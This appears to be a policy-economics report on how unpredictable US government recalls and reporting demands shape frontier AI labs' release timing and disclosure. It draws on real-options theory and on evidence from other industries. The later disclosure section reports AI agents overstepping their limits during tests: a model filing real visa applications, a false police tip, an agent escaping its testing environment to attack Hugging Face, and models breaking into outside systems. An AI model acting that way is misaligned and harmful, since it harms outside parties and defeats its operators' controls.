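A rival's experience is also an imperfect guide, because officials may treat two labs differently or a flaw may affect only one of the models. Suppose watching the rival would warn the lab of only some of the recalls it will face. If the lab gets no warning of a coming recall, it launches late, suffers the recall and loses 44. In the example, watching can be the best plan only if it warns the lab of at least 55% of coming recalls. The recall of Fable 5 might not have given other labs that much warning, because they could not tell which fact about Anthropic's case had been decisive.

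### Staging a release

*Valuing Options to Learn* (Murto 2004) gives the general theory behind the pilot. A firm planning an oil field is uncertain about both the oil price and how much oil is in the ground. It can follow the price by waiting, but it can find out how much oil there is only by developing the field or by paying for exploratory drilling first. The firm therefore has an option to learn as well as an option to invest, and must choose when to use each.

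Murto proves that the value of learning falls to zero when the project looks hopeless and when it looks so good that the firm would go ahead regardless. The same is true in the release example, where the pilot is the best available plan only when *p* is between about 0.38 and 0.85. If the risk is lower, the lab should launch, and if it is higher, the lab should give up on the model.

Pindyck, in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, makes a similar distinction for projects that take time to complete. A firm learns how much time, effort and material a project needs only by working on it, whereas the prices of labour and materials change whether or not the firm is working. Pindyck finds that these two types of uncertainty affect investment very differently. A government that reacts only to releases creates the first type, which gives a lab a reason to begin on a small scale.

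Because a pilot costs money, it must give better warning than a rival's launch does. A pilot that catches fewer than 68% of coming recalls is not worth running at any value of *p*. One with a small group of trusted partners may well fall short of that, since the events that set off a recall, such as an outside researcher finding a jailbreak, become more likely once everyone has access. Anthropic's early access for cyber defenders gave it no warning of the June letter. OpenAI's preview was more useful because it ended with clearance for the wider launch, although Commerce could still act later.

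There is also a theoretical argument against staging. *Uncertainty and Stepwise Investment*, by Kort, Murto and Pawlina, compares a firm that completes a project in one go with a firm that does it in steps. Steps let the firm time each stage separately, but the single large investment is cheaper in total. The paper finds that higher uncertainty makes the single investment relatively more attractive, despite the flexibility of steps. However, that uncertainty is about how the market develops, which the firm can watch without investing. In the pilot, the first stage itself produces the information. The result therefore counts against staging a release only to stay flexible, but not against staging it to find out what the government will do.

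So when officials use their discretion only after a release, labs should simply delay less often than one might expect. They have more reason to let a rival release first or to start with a small group of users. Outsiders can mistake either for a simple delay, because the public gets the model later in all three cases.

### When uncertainty speeds things up

In some models, uncertain policy makes firms invest sooner. Hassett and Metcalf (1994), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, observed that tax rates tend to stay fixed for years and then jump, whereas prices move constantly. They found that uncertainty about taxes speeds up investment, while uncertainty about prices slows it. In the journal version, Hassett and Metcalf (1999) compared a policy that drifts continuously with one that jumps. When policy jumps, the expectation of a switch reduces the gain from waiting, and firms can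 invest sooner as tax uncertainty rises.

The risk that launching will become more expensive can lead a lab to release sooner. Suppose a lab does not know how popular its model will be. Revenue will be 160 or 20, with equal probability, and launching costs 60. Releasing now earns 30 on average. If the lab waits a quarter to learn about demand, it loses a fifth of the revenue but launches only if demand is high, so it earns (128 − 60)/2 = 34 on average. It therefore waits. Now suppose there is a probability *q* that the government will add 20 to the cost of every launch after this quarter. Waiting then earns 34 − 10*q* on average, so the lab does better by releasing now if *q* is above 0.4.

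Hurrying makes sense only because an early release avoids the new cost. If the government imposed the same 20 on models already on the market, releasing now would be worth 30 − 20*q*, and waiting would look better as *q* rose. So a lab has a reason to hurry if it expects a stricter pre-release process that exempts existing models, but not if it expects a recall, which applies to models already released.

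*Investment under uncertainty and policy change* (Pawlina and Kort, 2005) models a situation closer to a frontier lab's. Policy changes when some measure of the economic environment reaches a trigger, and the firm knows only how likely different values of the trigger are. In an earlier version with the same title (Pawlina and Kort, 2001), the change is a sudden rise in the cost of investing, for example because the government cuts a tax credit. The AI equivalent would be a rule that applies once models reach a level of cyber ability that the government keeps secret.

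They find that when a firm has a fairly precise idea of the trigger, a little more uncertainty makes it invest sooner, but when it has only a vague idea, more uncertainty makes it wait for a better project. A plausible explanation is that a firm with a good estimate wants to invest just before the change, and needs a larger safety margin as the estimate gets worse. A firm with almost no idea where the trigger is can't time its investment to beat it, so it gains less by hurrying. On this account, a government that hints at its threshold might cause a rush of releases just below it, while one that reveals nothing might cause some delay.

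The wider literature doesn't support a general rule that uncertainty delays investment, or that it speeds investment up. *The Impact of Tax Uncertainty on Irreversible Investment* (2007) finds that the effect on timing is ambiguous when a firm's whole tax bill is random. Gryglewicz, Huisman and Kort (2008), in *Finite project life and uncertainty effects on investment*, point out that models of investment under uncertainty typically assume that projects last forever. When projects have a limited life, more uncertainty doesn't always raise the threshold for investing. That assumption matters for AI because a lab may replace its best model within months.

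Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after the executive order, but had begun preparing the launch before the order. There is no public evidence that the order led the company to hurry the launch or otherwise change its date.

### What competition does to the value of waiting

Pindyck notes that firms cannot always wait, for example when a market has room for only one firm and a competitor is about to enter. Economists use the term "pre-emption" for moving early to stop a rival from getting there first. In the release example, the lab loses a larger share of revenue by waiting when its rival is stronger. That loss soon outweighs the benefit of waiting, even if waiting reveals the government's position perfectly.

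| Revenue lost by waiting a quarter | Waiting beats releasing now when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 40% or more | never worthwhile |

At 40%, a late launch only just covers its cost, so a lab gains nothing by waiting. This is one reason to doubt that leading labs will hold models back for long, at least while they fear each other more than the government. A recall risk that threatens every lab equally may change this a little, because a rival that releases first also faces the risk first.

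*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) applies pre-emption to frontier labs. Each lab's model improves with more development time, but releasing first brings an advantage, and society bears some of the harm from a premature release. In equilibrium, labs release earlier than is best for society. The paper analyses minimum quality standards, compulsory delays, voluntary commitments and safety taxes, but not recalls. Its finding on compulsory delays is still relevant because the executive order's early-access period of up to 30 days is similar in form, although voluntary. When every model must wait a fixed time after its announcement, labs race to announce and the model's quality is set at that point, so a worse model comes out after a longer wait. Officials seem to have reduced this danger by asking for models that are close to release, which makes it harder for a lab to start the early-access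 period with an unfinished model.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models an extreme case of pre-emption. Two identical players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform any human cognitive task. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and has value *V*, of which the runner-up gets a share *S* and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise, a catastrophe occurs and each player loses *D*. More time on safety research raises *π*.

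A player deploys as soon as leading is better than following. Both players suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so *D* cancels out of the comparison, and the threshold for deploying first is *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*]. A player with no rival to worry about would wait until deployment covered its full expected cost, which requires a value of at least [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*π*]. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region", in which both players race even though each expects to lose by deploying.

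If *I* = 10, *π* = 0.8, *D* = 100 and *S* = 0 (the winner takes everything), players race once *V* reaches 12.5, although deployment makes sense for the leader only once *V* reaches 37.5. Doubling the damage from a catastrophe raises the deployment threshold to 62.5 but leaves the racing threshold at 12.5. A bigger shared disaster therefore widens the range of *V* in which players race even though deployment doesn't make sense for the leader, and it doesn't slow them down.

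Tan considers two remedies, a private liability that falls on the leader alone and a rule that shares the prize. Tan does not model government recalls, but a recall would resemble the liability because it falls on the lab that released the model and so does not cancel out. If the leader expected to lose 6 on average from recalls, its threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20. This extension of the model uses only the expected loss. Tan derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment, and neither depends on volatility. We can therefore use the model to study how stricter intervention might slow a race, but not whether unpredictable intervention would.

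The results also depend heavily on the winner taking nearly everything. With the same numbers, if the runner-up got 40% of the prize, players would not race until *V* reached 62.5. Today's labs sell competing models side by side, and OpenAI had a model close to Anthropic's level within weeks. A lab can survive being second in that market. Tan's model is more useful for a lab that believes the next release could decide the contest, and such a lab would probably accept a high risk of recall.

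### Going quiet before a big release

The last model concerns what labs publish while they wait. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) starts from a familiar pattern in which AI companies stay quiet for a while, issue a series of small updates, go quiet again and then launch something new. In the model, a firm's technical and reputational standing changes at random, and only the firm can observe it directly. The firm has two real options. When its standing falls to a lower trigger, it can issue a patch, which is cheap and easy to reverse. When its standing rises to an upper trigger, it can make a pivot, such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to undo.

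The firm also controls how often it publishes performance and safety results. Buyers use these noisy results to estimate the firm's standing, and they adopt the product once the estimate is high enough. Buhai shows that if the firm can control publication easily enough, it will stop publishing for a short period near each trigger, so buyers' beliefs cannot jump while it decides whether to act. Results should therefore come out less often and vary less just before a major release, and both frequency and variation should jump when the release arrives. Buhai proposes to test this with release notes and published evaluations.

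Buhai assumes that the firm commits to a publication policy and that everyone can see when publication is off, so the firm's silence is not concealment in the ordinary sense and buyers draw no bad conclusion from it. The model includes no government or recalls. If a government aimed recalls mainly at big new AI models, the closest equivalent in Buhai's model would be a higher cost for a pivot. Firms would then have a reason to leave longer gaps between major releases and to improve existing AI models in small steps, although Buhai does not analyse that case.

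Buhai's model is most useful as a baseline, because its firms go quiet before a launch even though the model has no regulator. A lab that does the same may therefore not be hiding anything from the US government. To attribute the silence to recall risk, an observer would have to show that labs now stay quiet for longer than they did before similar launches in 2025 and early 2026.

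## What did firms in other industries do when rules were uncertain?

Firms in other industries have mostly invested less when they could not tell what the government would do next. Researchers have found this among US power companies, Chinese start-ups and listed US firms in general. This pattern fits real options theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that firms invest less when they expect to lose money. Few studies can separate the two explanations, and their findings apply only loosely to AI labs.

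### The cost of going first

Makers of high-risk medical devices need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell them. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by the economist Ariel Dora Stern, compares the first device in each category with later ones. The data ran from 1977 to 2007 and, in the working paper, covered 847 approvals in 249 categories, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). The first device waited 34% (7.2 months) longer for approval, which implies about 28 months, compared with 21 for later devices. Stern estimates that a delay this long costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

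Stern found that the technology's novelty had little to do with the delay in approvals. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which the FDA first approved in 1983. From 1998, some modified versions fell into a new category and took longer to approve, even though the agency had assessed defibrillators for years.

Written guidance helped speed up the approval of medical devices. After the FDA explained how it would judge a type of device, approval times fell by about 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents, 5.5 for intravascular stents, 4.9 for catheter ablation devices and 2.8 for heart valves. In an early version of the research, Stern (2014) put the average fall for later entrants at about 40%.

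These figures measure how slowly the FDA worked, so they are only indirect evidence of how firms behaved. The sample also leaves out firms that gave up before approval. Finally, the FDA chose when to publish guidance, and if it tended to do so once reviewers had settled on an approach, some of the improvement would have happened without the guidance.

The study's one finding about firms' choices, from the 2014 version, is that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. Firms with little money to spare seem to have let others find out what the FDA wanted.

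Closer contact with a regulator may also help. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2026) studied the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy Designation, which gives developers of promising drugs more intensive advice from the agency. The designation shortened clinical development by 23% with no effect on the drugs' later safety record, and inexperienced firms benefited most. But it also led to simpler trials, so developers may have gained from easier requirements as well as clearer ones.

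### How much firms invest

Real options theory applies well to wind farms, because they cost a lot to build, last for decades and are expensive to move. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, studied US states that required electricity suppliers to get a share of their power from renewable sources. A company that builds a wind farm to meet this requirement is worse off if the state later drops the requirement.

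Fabrizio could not directly observe how much companies feared a repeal, so she looked at whether each state had repealed a different law. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, and eight later repealed them. Companies invested less in new renewable plants in those eight states.

Preliminary figures in Fabrizio's 2011 slides, *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, suggest that new capacity grew much less after a renewable requirement took effect in states that had previously repealed a restructuring law. Average new capacity rose from 45 to 108 megawatts a year in those states, compared with 28 to 204 in states without a repeal. A past repeal weakened investment aimed at the state's own requirement but made no clear difference to investment aimed at demand elsewhere in the region. This is good evidence that companies distrusted the state's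 policy, because a state that was simply a bad place to build would have lost both kinds of investment. The main weakness is the small sample of 49 states, only eight of which had repealed a restructuring law.

Uncertainty can also speed up investment, as some of the models predict. American wind developers have rushed to finish projects before a federal tax credit was due to expire, because they could not be sure Congress would renew it.

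In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) built a monthly index from ten US newspapers by counting articles that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation" or "White House". To check the method, trained students read 12,000 articles, and an index based on their judgements closely matched the computer-generated one, with a correlation of 0.86 in quarterly data.

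They then compared more than 21,000 listed US firms between 1985 and 2012. When the index rose, firms that depended more on sales to the federal government cut investment more. For a firm that makes a quarter of its sales to the government, the rise in the index from 2006 to 2012 implies a one-time fall of 0.68 percentage points in the quarterly investment rate, about a sixth of the median rate. Sales growth showed no significant change. Real-options theory predicts this difference between investment and sales, because a firm can put off building a new factory while it keeps selling what its existing ones make.

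In that comparison, a firm is exposed to policy if it sells to the government, which is different from being regulated by it. Baker and colleagues also built indexes of uncertainty about particular areas of policy. Health-care firms invested less when uncertainty about health policy rose, and financial firms invested somewhat less when uncertainty about financial regulation rose, though the effect was smaller. Defence firms showed no significant response to uncertainty about national security, possibly because wars bring them orders as well as making policy less certain.

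Governments often change policy because the economy is in trouble, so bad news could raise the index and reduce investment at the same time. The paper therefore describes its results for individual firms as suggestive of a causal effect.

### Who enters, and what they build

China's crackdown on internet platforms, like the June 2026 recall, happened quickly. In December 2020 the Communist Party announced plans to strengthen antitrust enforcement. Regulators then acted so often that Marco Colino, in *The Incursion of Antitrust into China’s Platform Economy*, called keeping up with them "a quasi-impossible endeavor". New guidelines for platforms took effect in February 2021, and two months later regulators fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its sales.

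The guidelines came without warning, and the government had issued no official list of the platforms they covered, according to *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, a working paper by Rong, Sokol and colleagues (2023). The researchers used fines and past investments to infer that six platforms were covered. They then compared 41 industries in which those six were prominent with 127 others, for a year before and a year after the guidelines. The data cover 19,196 start-ups and 16,984 investments, and leave out the six platforms' own investments.

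*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, summarises published results in which monthly investments in the affected industries fell by 22.66% relative to other industries, and the number of new firms fell by 17.37%. Early-stage funding accounted for most of the decline in investment. One would expect the opposite if restraining big companies simply made room for small ones.

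About four-fifths of the relative decline came from growth elsewhere that the affected industries missed. In the working paper, the affected industries went from an average of 3.43 investments a month to 3.08, a drop small enough to be chance, while the other industries rose from 3.84 to 5.18. If investors moved money from the affected industries to the others, the comparison counts that money twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other, and so exaggerates the effect on total investment.

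The entrepreneurs who did start companies in the affected industries tended to avoid business models like those of the big platforms. Uncertain rules seem to change what firms build in other fields too. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen report that some firms shifted from radical new products to small improvements after the EU's data protection law took effect, and suggest that uncertainty about how to comply may be partly responsible. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* studies nanomedicine, the medical use of tiny particles and devices, after a 2007 FDA report on how the agency would approach it. Regulatory uncertainty slowed the move from research to practical applications, particularly for the newest topics.

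### Were firms reacting to strictness or to unpredictability?

The Chinese guidelines created uncertainty, but they also restricted platforms' exclusive deals with sellers, favouring of their own products, and acquisitions. The limits on acquisitions made a start-up whose best hope was a sale to Alibaba or Tencent less valuable, even if its founders understood the new rules perfectly. Rong and colleagues attribute the decline largely to uncertainty, but their comparison captures the effect of the whole crackdown and does not measure investors' uncertainty separately.

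Strict rules can have large effects by themselves. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied cases in which the FDA loosened its rules for some established types of medical device but not others. The loosening led to more and better new technologies and brought in more firms. So a crackdown that only raised costs could plausibly have produced a good part of the Chinese decline.

The same problem affects Fabrizio's study, though less obviously. Suppose a wind farm costs 90 to build and will earn 100 if the state keeps its renewable requirement, or 40 if the state repeals it. A 20% chance of repeal reduces expected revenue to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88, so the company doesn't build. It also wouldn't build if the state offered a weaker requirement worth 88 and guaranteed never to change it. A possible repeal both lowers the expected return and widens the spread of outcomes, and either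 could explain why companies stayed away.

| Study | What changed | Firms' expected costs or losses | Spread of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | The FDA published guidance | Probably fell, as approval took less time | Fell |
| Fabrizio | A state had repealed an earlier energy law | Rose, because it might repeal another | Rose |
| Baker and colleagues | Newspapers wrote more about uncertain policy | Partly held constant | Rose |
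| Rong and colleagues | China restricted and fined its platforms | Rose | Probably rose |
| Rogers | The FDA loosened its rules | Fell | Unclear |

Baker and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of unpredictability because they control for how much the government buys and, in some tests, for how much forecasters expect it to buy. Their main result therefore should not come from firms that cut investment only because they expect fewer orders. But they have no equivalent control for how strict regulation is, so their findings on health care and finance could still reflect firms' fear of tougher rules.

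### Looking for evidence from AI

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen wrote their April 2026 review for a debate about AI laws, but the studies they cite on uncertainty come from other fields, such as medical devices and corporate finance. It is unclear whether anyone has since published an event study of the June recall. An event study compares a company's share price just after some news with the price expected from the overall market's movement.

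Such a study would be difficult in this case. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic after the US stock market had closed for the weekend, so Monday's prices would also have reflected two days of other news. Large listed companies with a stake in the frontier labs, such as Amazon, have so many other businesses that the loss of one model might barely affect their share prices. Any fall would also mostly measure how much money investors expected to lose, which reflects how strict the intervention was rather than how unpredictable it was.

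Share option prices would be more useful, because an option is worth more when investors expect the share price to move a long way in either direction. Baker and colleagues used these prices to measure uncertainty around individual firms. Among financial firms, this measure rose with uncertainty about financial regulation, even though the government buys very little from them. A researcher could use the same method to test whether the June recall made future AI profits harder to predict, separately from whether it reduced them.

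### What carries over to frontier labs

Frontier models go out of date quickly, so labs are probably less willing to delay a finished model than power companies were to delay a wind farm. A delay as long as the one pioneering device makers faced could use up most of a model's time on the market.

The evidence on investment is more relevant to data centres and training runs. The comparison with renewable energy probably overstates the risk even for these, because a lab can reuse its chips, while a wind farm is worth far less without the policy that made it profitable.

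Another reason for caution is that there are only a few frontier labs, while the larger studies average over thousands of firms and often find the clearest effects among small or new ones. Leading labs have ample funding and direct access to officials. Their nearest equivalents in the Chinese case are the six big platforms, but Rong and colleagues did not set out to study how those platforms themselves responded. The results for start-ups are a better guide to companies that build products on a lab's hosted models. Those companies can lose their main supplier in an evening, as Fable 5's customers did, and their investors may well become more cautious.

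Stern's finding about pioneers may apply to AI labs, since Anthropic reached a new level of cyber ability first and met a harsher response than OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. But OpenAI also cooperated, so the difference may not be a penalty for going first.

National security makes the FDA's remedy harder to copy. The FDA could tell every manufacturer how it would judge a heart valve, whereas the US government keeps its threshold for reviewing AI models classified. But the defibrillator case suggests firms can face long procedural delays even when the regulator understands the technology well. Officials could keep the threshold secret and still publish who decides, what evidence they need and how long a review will take.

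## Do labs disclose less about what their models can do?

Labs seem to have kept disclosing what their models can do since June 2026. Three of them warned the government about progress that could threaten encryption, and several publicly admitted, often late, that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Nobody appears to have measured whether labs' published safety reports have become less candid.

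Economists have studied why firms volunteer bad news and what makes them stop. For AI labs, the main danger of disclosure is that it might prompt an intervention.

### Why silence gives a firm away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a seller might reveal unflattering facts about a product. Buyers know the seller has the facts and can check any that are disclosed, so the seller can withhold facts but not lie about them. Sellers with the best products disclose first. Buyers then think less of the sellers who haven't disclosed, which gives those with the next-best products a reason to do so too. Economists call this unravelling.

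Suppose a third of labs have models with a risk of 0, a third 50 and a third 100, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. Customers and officials treat each lab according to how risky they think its model is. A lab's loss therefore equals the risk it discloses or, if it says nothing, the average risk of the silent labs.

If every lab is silent, each bears a cost of 50. Labs with no risk do better by disclosing, and when they do, the average risk among the silent labs rises to 75. Labs with a risk of 50 then do better by disclosing too. Only the riskiest labs stay silent, and they gain nothing by it because everyone can infer from their silence that they are the riskiest.

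### When disclosure brings its own cost

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops partway if disclosure is costly. Suppose disclosing a dangerous ability leads to an intervention that costs a lab 30 on average, however risky its model is. The safest labs still disclose, since they pay 30 instead of 50. But a lab with a risk of 50 stays silent, because it would pay 80 by disclosing and only 75 by staying silent. If the intervention costs 60, even the safest labs stay silent.

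These results assume that labs start out silent, but frontier labs had been publishing system cards, the reports on abilities and safety tests that accompany new models, for years before the recall. If outsiders expect all but the riskiest labs to disclose, a lab loses 100 by staying silent. A lab with a risk of 50 will then keep disclosing, because it loses only 80 by doing so.

| Extra cost of disclosing | Who discloses if silence is normal | Who discloses if openness is normal |
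|---|---|---|
| 0 | Labs with risk 0 or 50 | Labs with risk 0 or 50 |
| 30 | Labs with risk 0 | Labs with risk 0 or 50 |
| 60 | Nobody | Labs with risk 0 |
| 80 | Nobody | Nobody |

A habit of disclosure can therefore survive a moderate penalty, but it is hard to restore once lost. Labs with a risk of 50 keep disclosing until the penalty passes 50, but once they have stopped, they start again only if it falls below 25. So even if the June recall had no visible effect on disclosure, a few more recalls like it might reduce it.

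Ronald Dye identified another obstacle in 1985, which is that outsiders may not know whether a firm has any evidence to disclose. Suppose half the labs of each type have never tested their models. With no penalty for disclosure, the riskiest labs can now hide among the untested ones, and silence costs them 62.5 instead of 100. Openness also becomes more fragile. With a penalty of 30, a lab with a risk of 50 will always prefer silence, whatever was normal before. (A lab might even decide not to test.)

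Dye's problem is probably worse for incidents than for abilities. Outsiders know that a leading lab tests its new models, so a system card with no section on hacking would look suspicious. But they rarely know whether a model has misbehaved during an internal test, so they cannot infer much from a lab's silence about it.

In all these examples, only the average penalty matters. But unpredictability also has its own effect, as it does with a release, because the lab can wait to disclose something and can't take it back once it has.

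Suppose disclosing a problem earns a lab trust worth 40, but there is a 30% chance that the government responds with a penalty of 100. Disclosing now is worth 40 − 30 = 10 on average. Suppose the lab can also wait to see how the government treats a rival's disclosure, and the delay reduces the benefit by a fifth, to 32. The lab would then disclose only if the rival went unpunished, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 32 = 22.4. If the penalty were always 30, disclosing now would still be worth 10, but waiting would be worth only 32 − 30 = 2. Unpredictable penalties can therefore delay disclosures that a predictable penalty of the same average size would not.

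### Getting firms to report themselves

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 how a regulator can persuade firms to report their own violations. Suppose the regulator has a 25% chance of catching a violation and fines the firm 200 if it does. A firm that doesn't report will then pay 50 on average. If the regulator charges firms that do report slightly less than 50, they will report, and the charge will deter violations about as well as the fine did. The regulator saves the cost of investigating those firms, and the firms avoid the risk of a large fine.

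This works only if firms know roughly what reporting will cost. A firm that thinks it is equally likely to pay nothing or 150 expects to pay 75 on average, so it stays silent. Officials with wide discretion can therefore discourage reports even if they intend to be lenient.

American aviation has used a version of this bargain since 1975, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety problems. The FAA soon asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to take over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received about two million reports, which shows that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers when they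 know the terms, though it does not prove that the scheme prevents crashes.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has made companies a similar offer since 1995. A company that finds a violation itself, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This suggests that leniency works best when companies also face a credible threat of enforcement.

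The EPA's experience also suggests that self-reporting has limits, since Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that the typical self-reported violation was minor, often involving record-keeping. Both schemes exclude some of the most serious cases, and an AI scheme might well do the same. Governments most want to hear about the most dangerous abilities, but they will also find it hardest to promise restraint in those cases.

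### What labs have told the government

The best evidence that labs still disclose what their models can do comes from work on encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, about surprisingly fast progress in mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. These conversations began in the summer, so the labs probably spoke up knowing about the recent recall.

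In response, the administration asked the labs to pause the research. VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether all of them did. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

A request like this puts labs that disclose at a disadvantage, since a lab that complies gives up research while a rival that kept quiet can carry on. It may make labs slower to report their next discovery. But a lab could hardly have expected to keep its discovery secret for long when others were finding similar weaknesses. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the chance of getting caught was high. A private request to stop one line of research is also much milder than a worldwide recall.

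Labs may have dealt with more such requests than the public knows about. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but does not name them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials give better treatment to labs that come forward.

The government's response to Anthropic in October was harsher. In late September the company discovered that models being tested had been using real systems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and eventually filed 20 incomplete applications. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

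Anthropic reported the visa applications to the State Department on October 8. The next day it gave details of its incidents to the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the task force's leaders responded by telling the whole industry that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". The leaders did not specify any penalties.

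Events in the following week left the status of this demand unclear. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15. But the task force did put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing.

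The guidance at least defines some terms. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The agencies also want reports of near misses. But they exclude misbehaviour caused mainly by an attacker, so a jailbreak like the one behind the June letter would not count. Labs will not know how to report such cases until Michael's system is in place.

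The Philadelphia case shows why labs also need to know when the reporting period begins. The model sent its tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Hoefer recounts that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the incident. The delay would have been much shorter if counted from discovery, as the EPA does. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not say what counts as delay. A lab that uncovers an old incident might conclude it is too late to report it safely.

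A candid report also creates legal risks. Hoefer points out that it may describe what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor.

Officials understand this problem, but they have mostly tried to solve it for companies facing cyberattacks. In November the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). A White House memo of December 7 then told agencies to look for ways to reduce the liability that comes with reporting, according to Stan's *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (2026). Both measures are safe harbours, or first steps towards them, but neither clearly covers a lab whose own model carried out an attack.

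Labs may also care about who reads their reports. Officials at CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). By contrast, the FAA gave its reports to an agency that could not punish anyone. A lab that has spoken freely to CAISI's technical staff might say less if it expects the White House to hear everything.

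### What labs have told the public

After the June letter, some commentators predicted that labs would develop their models quietly and try to stay below the level that draws government attention. Others replied that labs had always had this reason to hide but had stayed visible because they need to raise money and attract talent, which is hard to do in secret.

The visible record so far fits the second view better. In a single week around the start of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released new models. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, observed that most models still came with some combination of benchmark results, safety evaluations and technical reports. But outsiders would not easily notice a model that a lab was developing in secret.

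Labs also admitted that their models had hacked real targets, an ability much like the one that had worried officials in June. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, as it recounts in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

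But labs did not always come forward quickly or by choice. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) notes that companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, some of the information also came from the companies that the agents had breached and from government evaluators. When a victim or a researcher is likely to reveal an incident anyway, a lab gains little by hiding it. These disclosures are therefore weaker evidence of how labs handle incidents that nobody else could see.

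Legal duties do not explain all of this openness. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, though OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. In late November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

Anthropic has also disclosed misuse by its customers. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes a company report from September that covered, among other cases, a surveillance system monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. A lab that feared any mention of danger would have little reason to publish such cases. But they let Anthropic show that it had caught the people responsible, so they are easier to disclose than a flaw in its own safeguards.

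The government has become less open. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. The news came out in the week of Fable 5's launch, before the recall, so the recall cannot have caused the pause.

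The pause still affects labs' incentive to disclose. When an independent body publishes its own results, a lab that leaves a dangerous ability out of its system card risks embarrassment. Without those results, the public relies more on what labs choose to publish. During the pause, an omission is easier to hide from the public than from government officials, who can still learn about it from CAISI's internal tests.

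### Has anyone measured a change?

There seems to be no published comparison of labs' transparency before and after June 2026. The best baseline is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of an annual scoring of AI developers. It found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but that outsiders often cannot reproduce the results and learn little about the methods. Five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. It suggests that major companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The index was published half a year before the recall, so middling transparency today would not be evidence that labs have begun to fear the government.

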